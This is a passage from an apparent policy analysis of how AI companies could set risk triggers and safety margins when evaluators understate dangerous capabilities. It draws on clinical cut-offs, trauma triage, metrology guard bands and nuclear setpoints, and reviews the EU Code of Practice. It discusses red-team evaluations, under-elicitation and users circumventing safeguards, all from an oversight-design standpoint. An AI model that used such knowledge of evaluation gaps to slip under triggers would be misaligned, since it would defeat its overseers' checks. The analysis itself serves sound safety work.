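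Better tests may help with the ordering. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares campaigns in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine, which would lower a 40% probability to about 7%. If it instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failed attempt lowers that 40% only to 31%. The success rate against dangerous models is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone shows very little about the value of the test.

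### Correcting the same bias twice

Evaluators who learn that they tend to understate risk may start to raise their own estimates. If they triple their odds, their estimates become accurate, and the company's 3.6% trigger is too low. Every model with a true risk between 3.6% and 10% then sets off a false alarm. If they overcorrect and state three times the true odds, even the model with a true risk of 2% gets an estimate of 5.8% and safeguards it doesn't need. A company causes the same kind of false alarm if it corrects the estimates itself and also lowers the trigger.

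Double correction is especially likely when several people handle an estimate before a decision, as they do at the large AI companies. Each may add caution without knowing that others have. If an evaluator, a report writer and a committee each double the odds, an accurate estimate of 2% becomes 14%, which would set off even the uncorrected trigger.

The remedy is to ask evaluators for their honest estimate, record it unchanged, and correct it once, at a stage everyone knows about. The record then shows what the bias was before the correction, so the company can tell whether it has shrunk. Evaluators may also shift their numbers on purpose to get the decision they want, and a fixed correction can't account for that.

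### Losses too large or too uncertain to put in the formula

The formula requires a value for L, but nobody knows L to within a factor of ten for a catastrophe. Someone who thinks that needed safeguards avert a loss 10,000 times their cost would set the threshold at one in 10,000, while someone who thinks the loss is 100 million times their cost would set it at one in 100 million. These thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000, which is far larger than the effect of a bias that divides the odds by three.

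Such low thresholds also require more evidence than tests can provide. Kaur gives a formula for the number of test prompts a model must pass to reduce the odds that it belongs to a more dangerous class. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 prompts and an acceptable one does so half as often. To lower the chance that it is dangerous from 1% to one in a million, a model would need to pass about 1.8 million independent prompts without a failure. If both rates were 1,000 times higher, about 1,800 prompts would be enough. When no realistic test could bring a model below the threshold, following the formula means adding safeguards every time, whatever the evaluators estimate.

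With less extreme uncertainty, the formula can still settle some cases. *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* describes a proposal by Quanstrum and Hayward for doctors who are unsure of a treatment's benefits and harms. The doctors would recommend treatment above an upper threshold, advise against it below a lower one, and leave the choice open in between. If a company thinks L is between 4 and 99 times C, its thresholds are 20% and 1%. Evaluators who state a third of the true odds would report these risks as 7.7% and 0.3%. Of the three example models, with stated risks of 0.7%, 5.6% and 18.2%, only the last falls outside this range, so this company would gain more from a better estimate of L than of the bias.

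A company that can't agree on L can infer it from a trigger it already has. Any trigger implies a view of the relative losses, as the doctor's biopsy threshold did in Vickers and colleagues' example. If a company acts at a true risk of 10%, it is treating a missed trigger as nine times worse than a false alarm, and if it acts at 1%, as 99 times worse. If it keeps a 10% trigger without correcting for evaluators who state a third of the true odds, it won't act until the true risk is 25%, which treats a miss as only three times worse.

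## How clinical guidelines cope with biased estimates of risk

Doctors have worked with biased estimates of risk for decades and, unlike AI companies, they usually learn the outcome. Many clinical guidelines set a cut-off, which is like a trigger in an AI safety policy, and patient records show how well different ways of allowing for the bias have worked.

### A heart-risk score that read too high

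In 2013 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, which together write the main US guidelines on heart disease, adopted a formula called the Pooled Cohort Equations. It uses a person's age, sex, race, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes status to estimate their chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The guideline recommended a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for people whose estimated risk was 7.5% or more.

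Researchers had built the formula from about 25,000 people in studies that began between the late 1960s and the early 1990s, and heart attacks have become rarer since. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Looks at CV Risk Scores For Multiethnic Population* (2015) reports a test on 4,227 people in which the formula and three older scores all overestimated risk. In the ten-year results given in its later article, *Overestimation of Cardiovascular Events Risk by the Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Score* (2016), the average prediction was 9% for women and 14% for men, but only 4% of the women and 7% of the men had an event. Rana, Tabada and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of the Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk Equation*, found a bigger gap in a large health system. Among people with a predicted five-year risk of 5% or more, the actual rate was 1.85%.

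The American Heart Association introduced a replacement formula called PREVENT in 2023. It draws on the records of about three million people, adds kidney function and leaves out race. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formulas on 6,098 people from a long-running US study, of whom 366 had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Depending on the risk category, the number of events was 50% to 64% of what the old formula predicted, and 81% to 115% of what PREVENT predicted.

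PREVENT ranked people by risk about as well as the old formula, with discrimination of 0.727 compared with 0.730. It corrected the old formula's bias, which ran in one direction.

### A new score with the old cut-off

When the association introduced PREVENT, an accompanying statement said that doctors could use it within the existing guidelines, which still had the 7.5% cut-off. *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) estimated that using PREVENT with those guidelines would move 53% of adults aged 40 to 79 with no history of heart disease or stroke to a lower risk category and 0.4% to a higher one. The number of people taking statins or advised to take them would fall by 14.3 million, and the number for blood-pressure drugs by 2.6 million.

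The typical person who lost a statin recommendation was 63 years old. Switching from the old formula to PREVENT lowered that person's estimated risk from 10.4% to 5.3% without any change in their health. Diao and colleagues projected 107,000 extra heart attacks and strokes over ten years, or about one for every 150 people who lost a recommendation.

Whether this would have been a mistake depends on what the 7.5% meant. If it meant a true risk of 7.5%, the old formula had caused millions of false alarms, and an accurate score should remove them. But going by Murphy and colleagues' figures, an old score of 7.5% corresponded to a true risk of about 4% to 5%, so doctors had actually been prescribing at that level. Keeping the 7.5% on an accurate score would have raised the real cut-off by at least half, though no one had argued for a higher one.

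### How the newest guidelines set their cut-offs

For people with mildly high blood pressure (130–139 over 80–89), the 2025 blood-pressure guideline changed both the risk score and the cut-off, from 10% on the old formula to 7.5% on a version of PREVENT that also counts heart failure. In *Shifting Thresholds*, Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues (2026) found that the share of adults eligible for drugs went from 36.4% to 36.6%, and that fewer than 1% of adults changed status in either direction.

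That figure leaves out another new rule. According to the American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025), people with a risk below 7.5% should also start drugs if three to six months of diet, exercise and similar changes don't bring their blood pressure down. *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines* estimates that the guideline could make as many as 19 million more adults eligible, mostly through this rule rather than the new cut-off, whose effect was close to neutral.

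The 2026 cholesterol guideline lowered its main cut-off from a ten-year risk of 7.5% to 5%. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, doctors should start a statin at 5%, may consider one between 3% and 5% after discussing it with the patient, and should use a high dose from 10%. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026) gives the reasons for the change. Estimates from the new risk formula, PREVENT, are 40% to 50% lower than those from the old one, and a cut-off of 3% on PREVENT covers about as many people as 5% did on the old formula. In trials, statins also did more good than harm among people with a ten-year risk of 3% or more.

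The trial evidence is the best of these reasons, because it concerns the true risk at which treatment is worthwhile. Keeping the number of patients steady avoids disruption but preserves any mistake in the old cut-off.

*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the changes on the number of adults who take statins or are advised to take them.

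| Change | Effect on number of adults |
| --- | --- |
| New score, cut-off still 7.5% | −10.4 million |
| Cut-off lowered to 5% | +7.4 million |
| Both together | −3.0 million |
| Whole guideline, including people for whom a statin is only "reasonable" | +20.8 million |

Most of the increase in the last row comes from a new criterion that lets people aged 30 to 59 qualify through their thirty-year risk. Other estimates of the total range from 11.2 million (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, 2026) to nearly 25 million (American College of Cardiology, *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline*, 2026). The recalibrated main ten-year cut-off covers slightly fewer people than before, so a reader who saw only these totals would wrongly conclude that the guideline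 had made it much more cautious.

Most people whose statin recommendation changed were close to the cut-off. Among Murphy and colleagues' participants, 506 lost a recommendation under the 5% cut-off and 215 gained one. Over the next ten years, 4.9% of those who lost a recommendation and 5.6% of those who gained one had a heart attack or stroke. Both rates are near 5%, so few of these decisions were badly wrong under either system.

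Under the main cut-off, 3.5 million fewer men qualified and 0.6 million more women did, probably because the old formula had overstated men's risk more. Raising or lowering the old cut-off could not have moved the two groups in opposite directions. Black adults lost recommendations at almost three times the rate of White adults, because the old formula had assigned them a higher starting risk. Diao and colleagues warn that this may widen an existing gap in treatment, since Black Americans die of heart disease more often and already take statins less.

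When the decision is uncertain, the guideline also lets doctors check with a scan that measures calcium in the heart's arteries. Among people whom the new score had moved below the threshold for statins but who had a lot of calcium, 12% had an event within ten years.

### When treatment hides the outcome

Some researchers dispute that PREVENT is the better guide. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found that in people not taking statins, PREVENT underestimated risk, while the older PCE formula was roughly accurate except in those at highest risk.

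A likely reason is that modern records include many people whose drugs have already prevented a heart attack. A score built on such records predicts risk under today's treatment, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one. If so, part of the old formula's apparent overestimate was a correct prediction about untreated people.

It is unclear how much of the overestimate statins explain. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs* found that patients taking statins at the start had only an 8% lower five-year risk than comparable patients, which is far too little to explain predictions that were twice the true rate. But this comparison doesn't account for patients who started taking statins later.

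Every successful safeguard makes the risk estimates behind it look too high to some degree. People with high estimates get treated, and the treatment prevents some of the predicted outcomes.

### Separate limits for misses and false alarms

At the scene of an accident, paramedics have a few minutes to decide whether someone needs a specialist trauma team. Undertriage means a severely injured patient doesn't get the team, and overtriage means the team is sent to someone who didn't need it. The American College of Surgeons recommends keeping undertriage below 5% and overtriage to no more than 25% to 35%, according to *Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients*.

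The limits are unequal because the two kinds of error cause unequal harm. As *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* explains, a missed patient may lose the benefit of immediate expert care, while a false alarm doesn't directly endanger the patient. But a false alarm uses up money and staff, and it can leave an area short of ambulances.

Hospitals often miss their targets for both undertriage and overtriage. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* cites a review of 21 studies in which undertriage ranged from 1% to 72% and overtriage from 19% to 79%. Some of that spread may come from differences in how hospitals count these cases. The Swedish study *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation* followed 1,187 patients under one set of criteria.

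| | Severely injured | Not severely injured | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full trauma team | 43 | 107 | 150 |
| No full team | 50 | 987 | 1,037 |

Fifty severely injured patients didn't get the full team. They made up 4.8% of all patients without one, which meets the 5% target, but 54% of the severely injured, which far exceeds it. After the hospitals adopted new criteria, the 4.8% rose to 7.1% and the 54% fell to 49%, though chance could explain both changes.

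An AI company that promised to keep missed triggers below 5% would have to specify whether it meant 5% of the dangerous models or 5% of the models it cleared. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous and the company's rule catches two of them. The eight it misses are 80% of the dangerous models but less than 1% of those it cleared.

Patients are sometimes missed because staff don't follow the criteria. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* reports that a Swiss trauma centre had 20% undertriage and 76% overtriage. If staff had applied the criteria as written, undertriage would have been 4.6%, but overtriage would have risen to about 87%. More cautious criteria would have done little for patients if staff had kept ignoring them.

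The same study estimated what the centre would gain and lose by relaxing or dropping individual criteria. Under one criterion, the centre calls the team for any patient whose level of consciousness is even slightly reduced. Limiting this to patients in a coma or close to one would avoid 28 false alarms but add 9 misses, or about three false alarms avoided for each added miss. Dropping a criterion that covers all passengers in car and truck accidents would avoid 257 false alarms and add 8 misses, or about 32 avoided for each added miss. A hospital that considers a miss ten times worse than a false alarm should leave the first criterion unchanged and drop the second. This comparison uses the same ratio of losses as the threshold formula but doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability.

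The benefits of a new guideline can fade. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, studied 281,268 injured patients in a large regional system. New guidelines immediately cut the rate of undertriage by 15.2%, but the rate then rose by 2.4% a year over the next five years. If both figures are proportional changes, undertriage ended less than 5% below its original rate.

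### Findings in place of an impression

Doctors used to X-ray most people who came to an emergency department with a twisted ankle, although only about 15% had a significant fracture. Ian Stiell and colleagues in Canada developed the Ottawa ankle rules to identify patients who can safely go without an X-ray. The doctor presses on a few specified points of bone in the ankle and midfoot and asks the patient to take four steps. If none of the points is tender and the patient can take the steps, the patient doesn't need an X-ray.

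Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani (2006), in *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran*, tested the rules on 200 patients. The rules detected all 37 fractures, a sensitivity of 100%, and correctly ruled out a fracture in 40.5% of the patients without one. Under the rules, about 66 people could have avoided an X-ray, and about 97 would have had an unnecessary one. With only 37 fractures, the true sensitivity could still be as low as about 90%, but studies elsewhere also support the rules. *Implementation of Ottawa Ankle Rules in University Hospital Emergency Room* reports 31.8% fewer X-rays at one hospital and cites a 2003 review that found the rules could accurately exclude fractures and avoid 30% to 40% of unnecessary X-rays.

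A doctor who habitually underestimates the chance of a fracture can follow these rules as well as anyone else, because they don't require the doctor to estimate it. Bias could still enter if an examiner pressed too gently, but examiners usually agree on the findings. The rules leave less to judgment than the HCR-20 violence checklist, which lets the assessor decide the final rating.

To achieve this certainty, the rules still send most people without a fracture for an X-ray, which is acceptable because an X-ray is cheap and quick. A rule that delayed 60% of harmless AI models would need a much better justification.

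### Hospice care and the six-month prognosis

Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, pays for hospice care if doctors certify that a patient probably has six months or less to live. The rule doesn't adjust for whether doctors tend to overestimate or underestimate how long patients will live.

Christakis and Lamont (2000) asked doctors for a prognosis whenever they referred a patient to one of several hospices. Across 468 predictions, the median predicted survival was 77 days, but the patients' median actual survival was 24 days (*A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care*, 2016). Only 20% of the predictions were correct to within a third (*Predicting life expectancy with a long short-term memory recurrent neural network*).

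If doctors generally overestimate survival by the ratio of those medians, about 3.2, they won't predict six months until the patient has about 56 days left. That would explain much of the delay in referral, but not all of it. The doctors in the study thought their typical patient had 77 days to live, so by their own estimates many had waited well past the six-month point. Correcting the prognosis wouldn't address other possible causes of delay, such as patients wanting to continue treatment or doctors finding referral hard to discuss.

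The study also probably understates the bias. It included only patients whom doctors had already referred, so it left out any dying patient whose doctor still expected them to live for a year.

Multiplying by 3.2 gives a corrected rule of referring patients when the doctor predicts about 19 months of survival. But the factor comes from patients very close to death, and there's no good reason to expect the same one for healthier patients. It also varies from study to study. In the 2016 review, doctors overestimated survival in most of the comparisons but underestimated it in five. In one of those five, the median prediction was 25 days and the median survival was 111 days.

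*The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, a later study, found a similar problem among 1,833 patients with advanced cancer. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right 77% of the time, but they predicted it for only 37% of the patients who died that soon. A rule that required this prediction would have missed nearly two thirds of those patients.

One response has been to ask doctors a looser question, whether they would be surprised if the patient died within the next 12 months. If they would not be, they consider palliative care. *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care* reports that only 37% of the patients flagged this way die within the year. That may be acceptable when the flag prompts a conversation about care, since having the conversation early does little harm.

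Asking for a range may help more. In Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues' *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (2005), cancer specialists estimated how long the worst-off 10%, the middle and the best-off 10% of similar patients would live. Their estimates were well calibrated for 102 patients, who had a median survival of 12 months. These patients were at an earlier stage than those in hospice, so asking for a range may not fully explain the good calibration.

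### Doctors who overestimate disease

In other judgments, doctors overestimate risk. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, gave 553 practitioners four clinical scenarios and asked how likely the disease was. The practitioners overestimated the probability both before and after the test results. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* found the same among 414 doctors in Istanbul, in all six of its scenarios.

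Doctors overestimate how likely disease is, but they also overestimate how long dying patients will live. Both errors favour doing more for the patient, which may partly explain them. Calling doctors "pessimistic" or "optimistic" is therefore too crude a basis for a rule that corrects their estimates. The AI forecasters who underestimated capability and overestimated its practical effect were inconsistent in a similar way.

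*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* suggests another explanation for Morgan and colleagues' result. Doctors know that missing a disease is usually worse than treating a healthy person, so they may raise their estimates to be safe. Suppose the true probability is 5% and a doctor reports 15% for this reason. If the guideline also sets a lower cut-off for the same reason, the harm of missing a disease is counted twice.

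This is only a hypothesis, but AI companies could easily test it. They could ask their evaluators for the probability and the recommended action separately, and see whether the stated probability falls once evaluators have another way to express caution.

### What AI companies can borrow

Recalibrating a risk score requires observed outcomes. Murphy and colleagues had 366 heart attacks and strokes to work with, whereas the aim with AI is to avoid even one catastrophe. Years without one provide little information. Suppose evaluators give each of 50 models a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, when the true chance is 3%. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is then 22%, compared with 61% if the evaluators were right. Such a year would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the evaluators' estimate over the true one by almost three. If the stated risk were 0.1% and the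 true risk 0.3%, it would multiply them by only 1.1.

The intermediate quantities are a better target. A company can measure how many novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help, or how many known flaws the model can exploit, and compare the results with what its evaluators predicted. But these records are small too. Only nine people completed the core tasks in the Active Site trial. Correcting an uplift estimate also does not reduce the uncertainty about the number of attackers.

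An AI company can measure the danger that safeguards would otherwise hide by testing a model with them switched off in a controlled setting, as OpenAI did with Sol. This is an advantage over medicine, where doctors can't ethically withhold statins from people at high risk just to measure their risk without treatment.

AI companies can adopt the practice of changing the score and the cut-off together almost directly. A company that raises the computing limit on a hacking test, for example, needs to recalculate any trigger it had set low to allow for the old limit. Ideally it would run both versions of the test on the same models, as the heart researchers ran both formulas on the same patients.

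Speed is a bigger obstacle. It was public by 2015 that the old heart formula overestimated risk, but the guidelines didn't change their cut-offs until 2025 and 2026. A ten-year response was slow but tolerable for a disease that changes over decades, whereas some AI tests become outdated within months.

Companies could take the idea of separate limits from trauma care, but not the 5% figure, because each miss there affects one patient, while a single missed model could harm a great many people. To find out how often their quick tests miss a dangerous model, companies would need to give the full expert assessment to a random sample of the models those tests had cleared.

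Stiell's team developed the Ottawa ankle rules by X-raying patients and seeing which findings reliably went with a fracture. A similar list for AI would need the same kind of comparison. Researchers could look for automated test results that have appeared every time experts later confirmed an ability. But unlike ankles, AI models change from year to year, so a list that worked for past models might fail on one that reaches the same ability in a new way.

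Organisations can have data on a bias and still not correct for it. Every hospice knows when its patients die, and published research has shown the direction of doctors' error since at least 2000, yet the six-month rule still relies on an uncorrected prognosis. The heart guidelines changed because researchers kept comparing predictions with events and the organisations that set the cut-offs acted on the results. An AI company that collects good data on uplift but gives nobody the job of revising its triggers could easily keep relying on uncorrected estimates, as hospices do.

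## Safety margins below the danger level

Researchers could correct the heart-risk cut-offs because they could count heart attacks, but engineers often have to set a limit without having seen the accident it guards against. They estimate the size of each error that could make a reading look safer than the true value, then set the trigger far enough below the danger level to cover these errors. That distance is the safety margin, and its size depends on how the errors combine.

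### Guard bands

A laboratory that measures mercury in waste water has to use an inexact reading to decide whether the true concentration is within a legal limit. *JCGM 106*, a 2012 guide from the international legal metrology body OIML and seven partner organisations, distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the reading. For an AI model, the tolerance limit is like the danger level and the acceptance limit is like a trigger. The gap between the two limits is called a guard band.

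With no guard band, a reading at the limit leads to the wrong decision about half the time. When the guide came out, the default guard band in ISO 14253-1, a standard for checking manufactured parts, was two standard deviations of the measurement error. If the tolerance limit is 100 and the standard deviation is 5, a factory using this guard band accepts readings up to 90. A part that reads 90 has a 2.3% chance of having a true value above 100, and the chance is smaller at lower readings.

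The guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. The guide's example is a police radar whose error has a standard deviation of 2% of the speed. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only at readings of 107 or more. This gives the driver the benefit of the doubt and leaves other road users to bear the risk of error.

A company that adds safeguards only when it has strong proof of danger gives its model the benefit of the doubt, so the public bears the risk of a missed danger. If the company instead leaves safeguards off only when it has strong proof that the model is below the danger level, it bears the risk of false alarms itself. The test and its error are the same in both cases. OIML's guide treats the choice as a matter of policy, because statistics can't determine who should bear the risk.

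Guard bands take up more of the permitted range when measurements are poor. Suppose a product has both a lower and an upper limit, and the standard deviation of the measurement error is a quarter of the distance between them. An inspector who wants 95% confidence that the product is within limits can then accept only readings in the middle tenth of the range, so the factory probably needs a better instrument.

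The guide also assumes that its users have already corrected every known systematic error. In another of its examples, a laboratory screens animals for nandrolone, a banned steroid. It adds a known amount of the steroid to ten clean samples, measures them, and calculates a guard band only after finding no significant bias. A guard band for random error would do little to offset the bias of AI evaluators who consistently understate capability. They need a separate allowance for that bias, as nuclear engineers have.

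### Shutdown settings in nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor's protection system acts automatically when a measurement such as pressure reaches a value called the setpoint. US regulations require a setpoint at which the system will correct a problem before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guide *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014) distinguishes the setpoint from the "trippoint", the true value at which the instrument acts in operation. Engineers know the setpoint, but the trippoint differs from it by an error they can't know.

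The final version of NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses a standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA). Engineers start from the analytical limit, the value by which the plant's safety analysis assumes that protection has begun. ISA (2000) explains that this limit doesn't normally allow for instrument error, so engineers have to account for that error when they choose the setpoint.

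Independent random errors seldom all go the wrong way at once, so engineers square them, add the squares and take the square root. Errors of 3 and 4 combine to 5, because 9 + 16 = 25. A systematic error in a known direction does not cancel out, so engineers add it in full.

Sometimes it is unclear whether an error is random or systematic. For example, a manufacturer might specify that an instrument's readings drift by up to 0.25% every six months, while the plant recalibrates the instrument only every 24 months. If the drift in each six-month period is random, the four periods combine to 0.5%. If the drift continues in the same direction, they add up to 1%. NRC staff and outside parties have discussed which method to use. The 2018 standard favours the larger estimate when engineers size the margin, but the smaller one when they set the tolerance for periodic checks, because a generous tolerance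 could hide a faulty instrument.

Those checks cover deviations in both directions. If an instrument's setpoint has moved outside its band, engineers must investigate before returning the instrument to service, even if the setpoint moved in the cautious direction. An AI company could apply the same rule to evaluators whose forecasts miss a test result by more than a set amount.

According to ISA (2006), the most common reason that setpoints at nuclear plants drifted out of compliance was that the plants had left too little margin. Some had set theirs at the limit. Others had put the setpoint so close to the end of the instrument's range that drift carried it out of range, and the protection could no longer act. AI tests have a similar problem at the top of their range. For example, Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench can't show how much further its ability goes.

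### A worked margin

In this invented example, a company measures an AI model's hacking ability on a scale where 100 is the danger level. The company knows from earlier comparisons with more thorough testing that its standard test reads 8 points too low on average. Scores also vary at random, with a standard deviation of 3 points between testing teams and 4 points between repeated runs. The company expects the model's true ability to grow by 4 points before the next test.

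| Part of the margin | Calculation | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known understatement | added in full | 8 |
| Random error | 1.645 × √(3² + 4²) | 8.2 |
| Growth before the next test | added in full | 4 |
| Total | | 20.2 |

The trigger is therefore 100 − 20.2 = 79.8. The factor of 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, in which 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average.

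We can check the result with a model whose true level is 96 today and will reach 100 just as the next test is due. Its test scores average 88, with a standard deviation of 5. The rule misses it if it scores below 79.8, which happens 5% of the time. The rule misses a model already at 100 less than 1% of the time.

The most common mistake would be to treat the understatement as another random error. The company would then take the square root of the sum of the squares of 8 and 8.2, which is 11.5, instead of adding them to get 16.2.

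| Treatment of the 8 points | Trigger | Chance of missing the model at 96 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added in full | 79.8 | 5% |
| Combined with the random allowance by squares | 84.5 | 24% |
| Left out | 87.8 | 48% |

The company can fairly treat its uncertainty about the bias as random error. If the estimated bias of 8 points has a standard error of 1.5, the total random error rises from 5 to 5.2 and the trigger falls to 79.4. The margin still includes the full 8 points. The earlier shift in log-odds is the same correction on a probability scale.

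Growth between tests should also be added in full, because successive models rarely get worse. If the company waits twice as long between tests, it should allow 8 points for growth, not the 5.7 it would get by treating growth in the two periods as random.

This margin causes many false alarms. A model at 90, which would reach only 94 by the next test, sets off the trigger about two times in three. A model at 80 does so about 6% of the time. The company can cut false alarms by reducing any part of the margin. Averaging four runs of the test would halve the run-to-run error and raise the trigger to 82.1. Testing twice as often would raise it to 81.8. Better elicitation that removed the whole understatement would help most, raising the trigger to 87.8.

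The calculation so far assumes that the company knows its random error exactly. The stricter nuclear standard requires 95% confidence that the allowance covers 95% of random errors, which engineers write as 95/95. The confidence requirement makes the allowance much larger when there are few past measurements. The next table assumes normally distributed errors and an observed standard deviation of 5.

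| Past comparisons | Random allowance | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 21.0 | 67.0 |
| 10 | 14.6 | 73.4 |
| 30 | 11.1 | 76.9 |
| No limit | 8.2 | 79.8 |

If the company can't assume a normal distribution, it could use the largest error from 59 comparable assessments, the smallest number that gives 95/95 coverage. An AI company is unlikely to have that many. When data are limited, the nuclear standard requires engineers to set a bound that they believe covers the error, write down its basis, and use it as though it met the 95/95 condition. The written basis at least lets a reviewer challenge the bound. But for an AI evaluation, the bound would come from expert judgment, possibly from the same people whose bias made the margin necessary.

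### Adding a percentage from past overruns

A company can also size a margin from its past errors without working out what caused them. The British Treasury has done this for public building projects, whose planners tend to underestimate costs. In 2003 it told them to add an "optimism bias" uplift, using percentages that the consultancy Mott MacDonald had derived from overruns on 50 large projects. The uplift on capital costs started at 24% for a standard building, 66% for unusual civil engineering and 200% for equipment and development projects. Planners could reduce it as they showed that they had dealt with the causes of past overruns.

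An Edinburgh tram project shows how hard it is to tell whether such uplifts work. In 2004 consultants reviewed a planned line estimated to cost £320 million, including an allowance for overruns. Using figures from past rail projects, they calculated that the city would need about £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The line that opened in 2014 covered part of that route and part of another, and cost £776 million. The plans had changed too much for a clean test, but an uplift of this size clearly didn't protect the project as a whole from overrunning. Finding out whether uplifts make budgets more accurate on average would require comparing many projects planned with and without them.

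For AI, the method would start with a list of past assessments. Suppose a company retested ten models with better tools, and their scores rose by 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 45%. The average rise is 11%, but the last model accounts for much of it. An uplift of 12% would have covered eight of the ten and put the trigger at 100/1.12, or 89.3, before any allowance for growth. The company shouldn't then subtract the 8 points for understatement as well, because the retest results already include it.

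The choice of which past cases to base the uplift on matters more than the arithmetic. The last model's 45% might be a fluke, or that model might be the first of a new generation that gains much more from better tools. AISI found that newer models benefit more from bigger computing budgets, which makes the second explanation plausible for hacking. If so, an uplift based on all ten models would be far too small. A planner who expects an uplift can also offset the British percentages by starting from a lower estimate.

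### The margin in the European Code of Practice

The most explicit requirement for a safety margin in AI is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under Measure 4.1, companies that sign the code must define risk tiers for each serious risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for three sources of uncertainty, which only partly match the worked example.

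| Source of uncertainty | The Code's examples | In the worked example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The source of the risk | capability improvements after the assessment | growth of 4 |
| The assessment | under-elicitation; "historical accuracy of similar assessments" | understatement of 8, random error of 8.2 |
| The safeguards | users circumvent them or switch them off | no equivalent |

The worked example has no margin for safeguards because its trigger only determines when to add them. A company that wants to release a model above the trigger also needs a margin for how well the safeguards work. If tests suggest that they stop 95% of attacks and the company needs them to stop 90%, the margin covers real attackers who succeed up to twice as often as the testers did.

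The phrase about historical accuracy is the most useful part of the measure because it gives a company a reason to record its estimates and compare them with what it learns later. Without that record, the company can't size this part of the margin. The Code also calls for estimates of when a company will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far, which help with the allowance for growth.

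Beyond this, the margin only has to be "appropriate". The measure doesn't set a size, a confidence level or a minimum number of past assessments. It also doesn't distinguish bias from random error, so a company could combine the two as a root sum of squares, as in the table above, and still argue that it had complied. It doesn't specify who should bear the risk when the evidence is unclear, although the chapter's preamble invokes the precautionary principle. A company may also state its risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", from which a numerical margin such as 20 points can't be subtracted.

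Companies that have signed the Code must explain their margins before release in a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the rules. The report must include "details of the safety margins incorporated" and describe the conditions under which the company's case would no longer hold. The AI Office may therefore have seen figures that the public hasn't. The Code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies can meet the law in other ways. The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the law, including by demanding information or recalling models.

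Public documents from 2026 are less informative. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary for the Code, promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving a size. Its one example is treating a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule that out, as it did with Astra in August. This is cautious, but the framework doesn't say how much doubt is enough. Google DeepMind refers to a "safety buffer", also without a size. A company can't quantify its margin without quantifying its danger level, and in July, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the updated frameworks of five leading companies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds altogether.

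METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) comes closer to a numerical margin. METR wrote it as a template for companies that need to comply with the Code, and doesn't present it as its own recommendation. One tier covers a model that succeeds half the time at hacking tasks that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The template doesn't specify the size of the margin, which is to be applied "based on uncertainty levels", but a tier defined by success rate and task length makes a numerical margin possible.

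When a threshold is measured in task length, the natural safety margin is a ratio. In AISI's experiments, the tight computing limit cut the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time by a factor of seven. If the same factor applied at a 50% success rate, a company testing under that limit would need to set its trigger at about 70 minutes to catch a model capable of eight-hour tasks. Raising the computing limit would be more sensible than setting the trigger that low.

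The template also proposes quick tests each time the effective computing power used in training doubles. The allowance for growth then has to cover one doubling, whether that takes a month or a year. When progress is uneven, this schedule is better than testing at fixed time intervals.

### Google DeepMind's early-warning levels

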